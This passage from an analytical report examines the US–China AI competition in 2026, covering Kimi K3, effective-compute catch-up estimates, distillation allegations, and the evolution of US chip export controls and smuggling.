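Moonshot's main innovation was a different way of saving memory. DeepSeek had made the record of each token smaller, but the total memory needed still grew with every token. In three of every four attention layers, K3 uses a memory of fixed size and overwrites old information as it reads. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) reports that in an experimental Moonshot model from 2025, this method reduced memory use by up to 75% and produced text up to six times as fast when the input was a million tokens long. The remaining layers look back at every token, which helps the model find details that a fixed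 memory might lose.

Moonshot also changed how information moves through the network. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes each layer's contribution as the network gets deeper. K3 instead learns which groups of earlier layers to draw on. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design matched the performance of an ordinary one while using 20% less training compute.

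Moonshot estimates that all its changes, including better data, made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training Kimi K2, its model from the previous year. Its announcement didn't give a training cost. Moonshot also wrote that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the work of speeding up the small programs that run on the company's chips.

### From "a matter of weeks" to several months

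The first reports described K3 as the end of the American lead. Axios published *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) on the day K3 launched. Two days later, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that America led by six to eight months. He put the new lead at "a matter of weeks," according to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026).

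Markets fell again. Share indexes in South Korea and Taiwan, where companies make many of the world's chips, fell more than 6% on July 17, and Japan's fell 4%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). Nvidia's shares were down just over 2% before trading opened in New York. An index of semiconductor companies lost about 10% over the week. K3 may not have caused all of these losses, because chip shares had risen steeply in previous months and were already unstable.

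Americans also disagreed about what K3 proved. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collected reactions from the first day. David Sacks warned that regulation was "how you lose the AI race." The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when China was spending so much less. None of them could have known much about how Moonshot made K3, because the model's technical report came out 11 days after the launch.

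Longer and more careful tests produced larger estimates of the gap. Within days, scaling01 had put K3 four to five months behind on general ability. On July 23 the joint British and American assessment found it far behind the frontier in hacking. By July 31 Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was estimating in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that China was six to eight months behind, the same range Fedasiuk had declared out of date two weeks earlier. McGuire wants tighter controls on computing power, and his account of K3 supports that policy by stressing the model's dependence on American technology.

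The early estimates were too short partly because K3 did best on the tests people could run first. On its first day, users could compare web pages designed by K3 and other models, and they preferred K3's. Evaluations of hacking and advanced mathematics took longer. scaling01 adds that American companies were probably holding back their strongest models because they were unsure what the law would let them release.

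The White House accused Moonshot of using banned American chips and of training K3 on data taken from American models. If true, these accusations help explain how Moonshot advanced so quickly, but they don't change how capable K3 is.

### How predictable was K3?

Kimi K3 was the latest in a year-long series of similar models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and the report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the training algorithm that Moonshot later extended for K3. Its successors K2.5 and K2.6 each became the top open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot also published papers on the fixed-size memory and the new connections between layers before using them in K3.

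Another warning came on June 16, 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. CAISI had estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GLM-5.2 assessment has July 8 on its cover but quotes a share value from July 17, so officials outside CAISI may not have seen it before K3 appeared. They could have tried the model itself, though, which had been public for a month.

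Epoch's method also makes K3 look like a continuation of earlier progress. By that measure, the gap shrank from about seven months in November 2025 to about five in July 2026, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the true change could be smaller. A five-month gap should not have shocked policymakers who had assumed six months, but those who had assumed a year had more reason to be surprised.

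K3's exact date, size and rank would have been hard to predict. GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 scored 57 a month later, three points behind Fable 5. But an analyst who had followed Moonshot and Z.ai would have expected some Chinese company to come close to the frontier during 2026. Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, announced a preview of its own 2.4-trillion-parameter model three days after K3.

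### Capability, price and openness

Many reactions to the two models combined surprise at their capabilities, their cost, and how freely DeepSeek and Moonshot shared them. These surprises have different consequences. A security official cares mostly about capability, while an investor may care more about price.

DeepSeek R1's price was the biggest surprise. At release, R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. Customers paid this price, so it was a better measure of DeepSeek's competitive threat than the disputed training cost. R1's capability was less surprising because the company behind o1 had announced a stronger model, o3, a month earlier.

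K3, by contrast, was expensive for a Chinese model, at $15 per million output tokens. A typical task on the Artificial Analysis index cost $0.95 with K3, twice as much as with GLM-5.2. The same task cost $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 with Fable 5. Max Weinbach, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, pointed out in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better and cheaper than K3.

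Investors nevertheless reacted to K3 as they had to R1, by selling shares in chipmakers. The sell-off made even less sense the second time, because K3 needs so many chips to run. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so just storing them requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more. Liu (2026) reported in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising.

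The openness of both models was predictable, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had published the weights of earlier models. Americans were less prepared for the consequences of an open model close to the frontier. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, and 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open weights. A ban could keep K3 out of American businesses, but users elsewhere could still download it.

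### China's own surprise

ChatGPT had similarly surprised Chinese developers in November 2022. They already had large models, including Wu Dao 2.0, a 1.75-trillion-parameter model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in June 2021. The main methods behind ChatGPT were also public, because OpenAI had published papers on GPT-3 in 2020 and on training models with human feedback in early 2022. But few people in either country had foreseen how useful and popular ChatGPT would be once anyone could talk to it for free.

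Chinese companies then hurried to catch up. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 using recorded demonstrations, and its shares fell by as much as 10% that day. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started that year, as Chinese investors and engineers turned to language models. Less than two years after Baidu's presentation, investors sold Nvidia shares in response to DeepSeek R1.

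## How can a developer with less computing power catch up?

A developer short of chips can make up for it by getting more out of each one. Training methods improve quickly and usually spread from one company to another, sometimes against the owner's wishes. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore reach the leader's present level in about a year, although the leader would have advanced further by then.

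### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, and a year later better methods give the same result with a sixth as many. If the company uses 10²⁵ operations again, it can train a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ with the old methods. If it also doubles the number of operations, it can train one that would have taken 12 × 10²⁵. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply and that forecasters need to account for both.

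Effective compute is a single number, so it hides some differences. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it but notes that some methods help more at one scale than at another. It adds that efficiency may rise faster for abilities that models already have than for new ones. That would help a follower, which is trying to reproduce existing abilities.

### How fast methods improve

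Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the performance of many models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the approach behind Epoch AI's index. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods.

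To find k, the team needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. Meta had trained several sizes of model with the same recipe in each of three Llama families, and these gave an average k of 0.168. The team then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, would produce the same gain, so the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about six each year.

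The true figure could be very different, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold gain, and the team could not explain the difference. When the team looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, it estimated a ninefold gain, with a range of 3 to 40.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), written for Anthropic, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan, said that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Estimates by Ho and colleagues are roughly consistent with this. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and better methods would have supplied about 0.3 points of that with no extra compute.

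Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, a figure that Our World in Data republished. If both figures are right, two American companies have competed at the frontier with training runs that differed in compute by a factor of nine or more. However, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra may also be too high.

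### A worked example

Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and both use the same methods. To reach the leader's present level, the follower must increase its effective compute tenfold. If its efficiency grows by a factor of e each year and its compute by a factor of g, this takes

t = ln 10 / ln(e × g) years

If efficiency grows sixfold a year and the follower adds no chips, t is 2.30/1.79, or about 1.3 years. If the follower also doubles its compute every year, t is 2.30/2.48, or about 11 months. The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate, so the table covers the range Ho and colleagues found.

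| Yearly gain in efficiency | Follower's compute stays the same | Follower's compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 40 months |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 13 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 11 months |
| 9-fold | 13 months | 10 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 7 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 6 months |

The most important assumption is that the follower learns better methods as quickly as the leader does. The calculation also assumes that these methods work as well on the follower's smaller training runs, and that the follower has equally good data and can devote the same share of its chips to one run.

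The leader can use the same new methods, which would also multiply its effective compute by ten over those 15 months. It would still be ten times ahead even if it bought no more chips.

The leading developers buy a great deal of compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Since 2010, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, according to Our World in Data. If the leader and the follower both increased their compute at that rate and became six times as efficient each year, the follower would stay about 8.5 months behind. A follower whose compute only doubled each year would keep falling further behind.

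A tenfold advantage in compute is a real but fairly short lead. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, it adds 0.39 points, slightly less than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months later.

China has roughly a ninth of America's AI compute, so the formula predicts a lag of about eight months. CAISI also estimated eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but estimates for Kimi K3.1 Pro ranged from three to six. The actual lag may be shorter partly because national totals exaggerate the difference between individual training runs. American companies divide their chips among several competing laboratories and many customers. Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train Qwen3-Max in 2025, so a Claude model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would have used less than seven times as many. The formula also leaves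 out what Chinese developers can learn from American models.

### How methods spread

A rival has several ways to obtain what the leader knows. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long a rival needs to find a substitute for an AI model withheld by its developer. The rival might build its own, steal one, distill one, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for another company to release something similar. If these routes are independent and each has a constant chance of success over time, their success rates add up.

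Suppose a rival would succeed on average once a year by reading papers, once every two years by hiring, and once every two years by distillation. Together, the three routes would produce two successes a year, so the expected wait is six months. Blocking distillation completely would lengthen the wait only to eight months. These rates are invented, and real routes overlap, but the example shows why a government that closes one route may gain less time than it hopes.

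Published research is the most open route. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with publicly available recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these public advances made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, a gain of a little under twofold a year. This is well below the sixfold estimate. Companies' secret knowledge may explain part of the difference, but the experiments were also small and covered only pre-training.

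Open weights spread capability more directly, because a developer can start from a finished model and train it further. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size. The advantage was largest for small models. Developers in each country also used the other's models, so American companies can learn from DeepSeek and Moonshot in the same way.

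Jin and colleagues also found that after the export controls of 2022, Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into compressing models and running them efficiently. The timing suggests that the chip shortage encouraged this work but doesn't prove it, because Chinese developers would have had commercial reasons to cut costs anyway.

People who change jobs carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed at large scale. It may fit in a conversation or a few pages of notes. Anthropic evidently believed that rivals could benefit from reading a description of its work. When the testing organization METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to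 protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

Sometimes a rival needs only to know that something is possible, as when OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning models worked. Followers can then work in the same direction instead of spending scarce compute on approaches that fail. scaling01 lists this as one reason Chinese models have improved so quickly.

A rival can steal either methods or weights. A stolen method is useful for every later model, and the thief may be able to memorize it. Stolen weights provide a finished model without the cost of training, but the files are large and therefore harder to move secretly. The thief would also need chips to run the model and would not learn how to build its successor.

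News reports sometimes confuse this kind of theft with distillation. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* describes foreign entities as breaking into American networks. But the White House memo it reports on is mainly about people who questioned American models and collected the answers, which does not require access to the weights.

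### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These contain more information than a single correct answer because they also show which wrong answers the teacher gives a relatively high probability.

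Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces. A developer can still send it many questions, discard the bad answers, and train its own model to predict the good ones token by token. This can replace some expensive reinforcement learning, because the developer's model starts with worked solutions, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to find its own by trial and error. A developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers, which scaling01 thinks may already count as distillation.

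The student still needs a capable base model, and it learns only about the subjects its developer asks the teacher about. It also tends not to overtake the teacher. *GATE* similarly notes that distillation does more to cut the cost of existing abilities than to create new ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "widely used and legitimate," since AI companies distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission.

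### What the Americans allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to improve their own models. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and regional restrictions.

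*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's figures for those exchanges as more than 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore made only about 1% of them. Its questions were about reasoning, while the other two companies focused on coding and the use of software tools.

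In an April 23 memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities, most of them Chinese, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defenses. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to authorize sanctions against those responsible and publish their names, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

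The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kratsios later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with answers those models had generated. V3 could have gained some of their knowledge indirectly this way, without the deliberate collection that OpenAI alleged in 2026.

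Fudan University, a state university in Shanghai, published a response to the Kratsios memo. The response treats distillation as a pretext for "a new round of technology controls" and attributes the memo to American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open models. American fear of competition could explain the memo's timing but would not show that the alleged campaigns never happened. Fortune (2026) describes a related dispute about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

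Anthropic's figures are the most detailed public evidence, but they come from a competitor. A count of exchanges also does not show how the Chinese companies used the answers. They might have used some for training and others for testing or ordinary work.

### How much of the gap could distillation explain?

Distillation on the reported scale could not have replaced pre-training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Long coding tasks produce more text, but even 20,000 tokens per exchange would bring the total to about 2%.

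The alleged exchanges could have helped much more with post-training, which needs far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of R1's training. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be about 16 times as many, and Moonshot's would be about four times as many. DeepSeek's 150,000 would be less than a fifth, so the exchanges would explain less about DeepSeek than about the other two.

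Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Training a model of K3's size takes longer than that, so answers from Fable could have shaped the last stages of K3's training but not most of its pre-training. Moonshot could have collected answers from older Claude models over a longer period.

K3's weakness at hacking is consistent with distillation, but a company that simply concentrated on popular commercial uses would get similar results.

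scaling01 looked for another sign by comparing how fast each country's models had improved. Since some point between August and October 2025, Chinese models had gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite China's smaller supply of compute. Distillation might be the cause. But scaling01 also suggests that catching up may simply be easier than leading, that the companies may have tuned their models for the tasks in the index, and that the comparison picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories. The analyst concludes that distillation helped to some extent but that nobody outside the companies knows how much.

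Ahmed's November report offers a rough upper limit on how much distillation helps Chinese developers. It warned that their lag could reach nine months. If Chinese models are now three to six months behind, the pressures described in the report would add three to six months. Export controls would account for some of this, leaving distillation worth a few months at most. This is only a forecast, but it fits Kratsios's memo, which says that distilled models do not reproduce the full performance of the originals. Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone," which is probably true, though engineering clearly mattered too.

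### Do the best methods need the most chips?

The worked example assumes that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) challenges that assumption. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the team had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

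The researchers found much of the missing gain when they compared models at different scales. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, an older network design, and to reach a better level it needed only 1/29 as much. They calculated that this advantage would grow to 352-fold at the scale of typical notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, together with a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data, made up 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They concluded that developers with more compute had gained more from new algorithms.

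If this holds for today's methods, a follower gets less from a discovery than the leader does. But the study's small developers were much smaller than any Chinese frontier laboratory. Some of its comparisons used around 10¹⁶ operations, about a billion times fewer than a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Its own models had at most 29 million parameters, so its figures for large models are extrapolated from much smaller ones.

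A tenfold difference in compute should matter much less than a billionfold one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and by four times at 10²⁵. If the benefit grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a developer using 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the larger amount, would still improve efficiency by about 3.1 times.

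In another invented example, Davidson supposes that a company triples its training compute while improving its methods. The new methods appear about 3.3 times as efficient on the larger run but would be only 2.5 times as efficient at the original scale. A follower with a third of the leader's compute would get only the smaller gain. In the catch-up example, a follower whose efficiency grew fourfold each year instead of sixfold would need 20 months instead of 15. Methods that work better at larger scale would therefore slow a large Chinese developer but not prevent it from catching up.

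More chips may matter most for discovering new methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement which pays off only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment, so a developer short of compute may never notice it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

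By this formula, a developer with equally good researchers but a tenth of the research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace. If the leader became six times as efficient each year, the follower, working alone, would become about 1.9 times as efficient. At that rate, it would need more than three and a half years to reach the leader's present level without new chips. Moonshot's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain between Kimi K2 and K3 suggests that Chinese laboratories have done better than that, partly because they do not work alone.

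The leaders may now be pulling away. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text from its own codebase after pre-training. Since February 2026, the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. The data cover only one company and one set of text, and Kaplan notes that such figures leave out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

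If AI systems do the research, a developer with fewer chips also has fewer researchers. In Tadepalli's formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would then have about a tenth of the labor and a tenth of the research compute. It would progress at a tenth of the leader's pace unless it could still learn the leader's methods.

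## Can export controls prevent a Chinese advance?

American officials try to slow Chinese AI with export controls, which require companies to get a government license to sell certain goods abroad. The controls mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. They have probably slowed Chinese developers, but China still has enough chips to train a frontier model.

### How a chip shortage slows a developer

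A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models, test fewer new methods, or run fewer copies of its finished models for customers and research.

This reasoning can fail in several ways. Chinese companies may avoid a shortage by buying chips designed to fall just under the legal limit, smuggling banned ones, renting chips abroad or making their own. A shortage also does less harm to a developer that has better methods or learns from American models through distillation. And a country short of chips can still complete one very large project by taking chips from other projects.

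By a rough calculation, that project could require tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that during training. Over 90 days, each chip would complete about 3 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, would take about 32,000 chips. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 300,000.

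The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even the larger run would need only about 15% of them. But those chips are spread across many companies that have customers to serve, and chips of different types are hard to link into one system. The controls can therefore make a frontier training run expensive for China but can't prevent one.

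### How the limits changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, issued the first broad chip controls in October 2022. BIS scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Regulators now call this score total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

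Nvidia cut the speed of the links between its chips to 400 gigabytes a second and legally sold the modified chips in China. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with one of them, the H800 (Jin et al.). Slow links leave chips idle during training while data moves between them, so DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units in each chip to manage communication.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under the export controls, and added lower limits for chips with high computing power for their area. It also put 13 Chinese chip companies and subsidiaries on its Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Foundries, which make chips to order, then needed a license to supply those companies.

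Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the new limits (2,400). The H20 is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has faster memory. It is therefore poor for training models but good for running them, because generating text requires repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
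|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Allowed until April 2025, then by license |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | BIS presumes it will refuse |

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to what Chinese companies need to make their own chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened controls on chipmaking machines, including some that foreign companies make with American technology. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.

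A month later the Biden administration tried to control chip sales worldwide. Under its diffusion framework, close allies could buy chips fairly freely and China could buy almost none. Most other countries each had a default limit of 790 million TPP (Mayer Brown, 2025), or about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. This rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

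The framework never took full effect. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the Trump administration said on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the framework and promised a replacement "in the future." The replacement took 18 months.

The administration also reversed its policy on the H20. In April 2025 it began requiring a license to export the chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration promised to grant the licenses.

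In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, just qualifies. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse such sales, but now considers each application separately. A seller's shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

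The January rule kept the presumption that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse licenses for chips going to data centers that Chinese companies run outside China. By May, Quartz (2026) reported, there were questions about whether some Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS had required licenses for such sales since November 2023, but it had moved the requirement into the diffusion framework and then stopped enforcing the framework. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, explained that the requirement still applied. Data centers that already had the chips could keep using them.

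On November 16, 2026, as Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on foreign data centers. The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI [super intelligence] models," according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Exporting advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil now requires a license, unless an American company runs the data center. Foreign data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license or face future restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

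The rule also exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Alibaba is both an online retailer and a leading AI developer, so the rule's effect depends partly on how officials apply this exemption.

### The order that shut down Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly applied export controls to AI models. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a license. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about individual Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). This letter covered Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 and applied to all foreigners, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

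Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence to the contrary.

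In the order, Commerce also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. DW adds that Commerce can restore the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

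The order kept Americans as well as Chinese users from using Fable for 18 days. It did not stop Chinese companies from continuing to build their own models, and 16 days after the order ended, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

### How many chips get through

Smuggling is the best-documented way around the export controls. Indictments and news investigations account for smuggled chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about the lowest total that Epoch AI considers likely. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a middle estimate of 140,000. These chips would have supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year.

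Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 107,000 H100-equivalents at $30,000 each, though some of it may reflect differences in how countries record trade. Still, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI doubts that smugglers can supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to close most of the gap with the largest American cloud companies.

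Chinese companies have found it easier to rent chips abroad, because American law did not clearly cover the practice. The Singapore company Megaspeed, for example, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies. It made deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion. American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

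Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power China rents. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about nine million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent. China cannot be renting more than that, and the lowest estimate of its share is 670,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk estimated that China has access to computing power equal to 2.8 million H100 chips from all sources, including rented chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI services need, but warned that both estimates could be wrong and match by coincidence.

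Stockpiles delay the effect of each new rule. DeepSeek was still training on H800s in late 2024, a year after BIS had restricted them.

China's own AI chip production depends on Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, the country's leading foundry. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses older ones and exposes the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Even so, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year.

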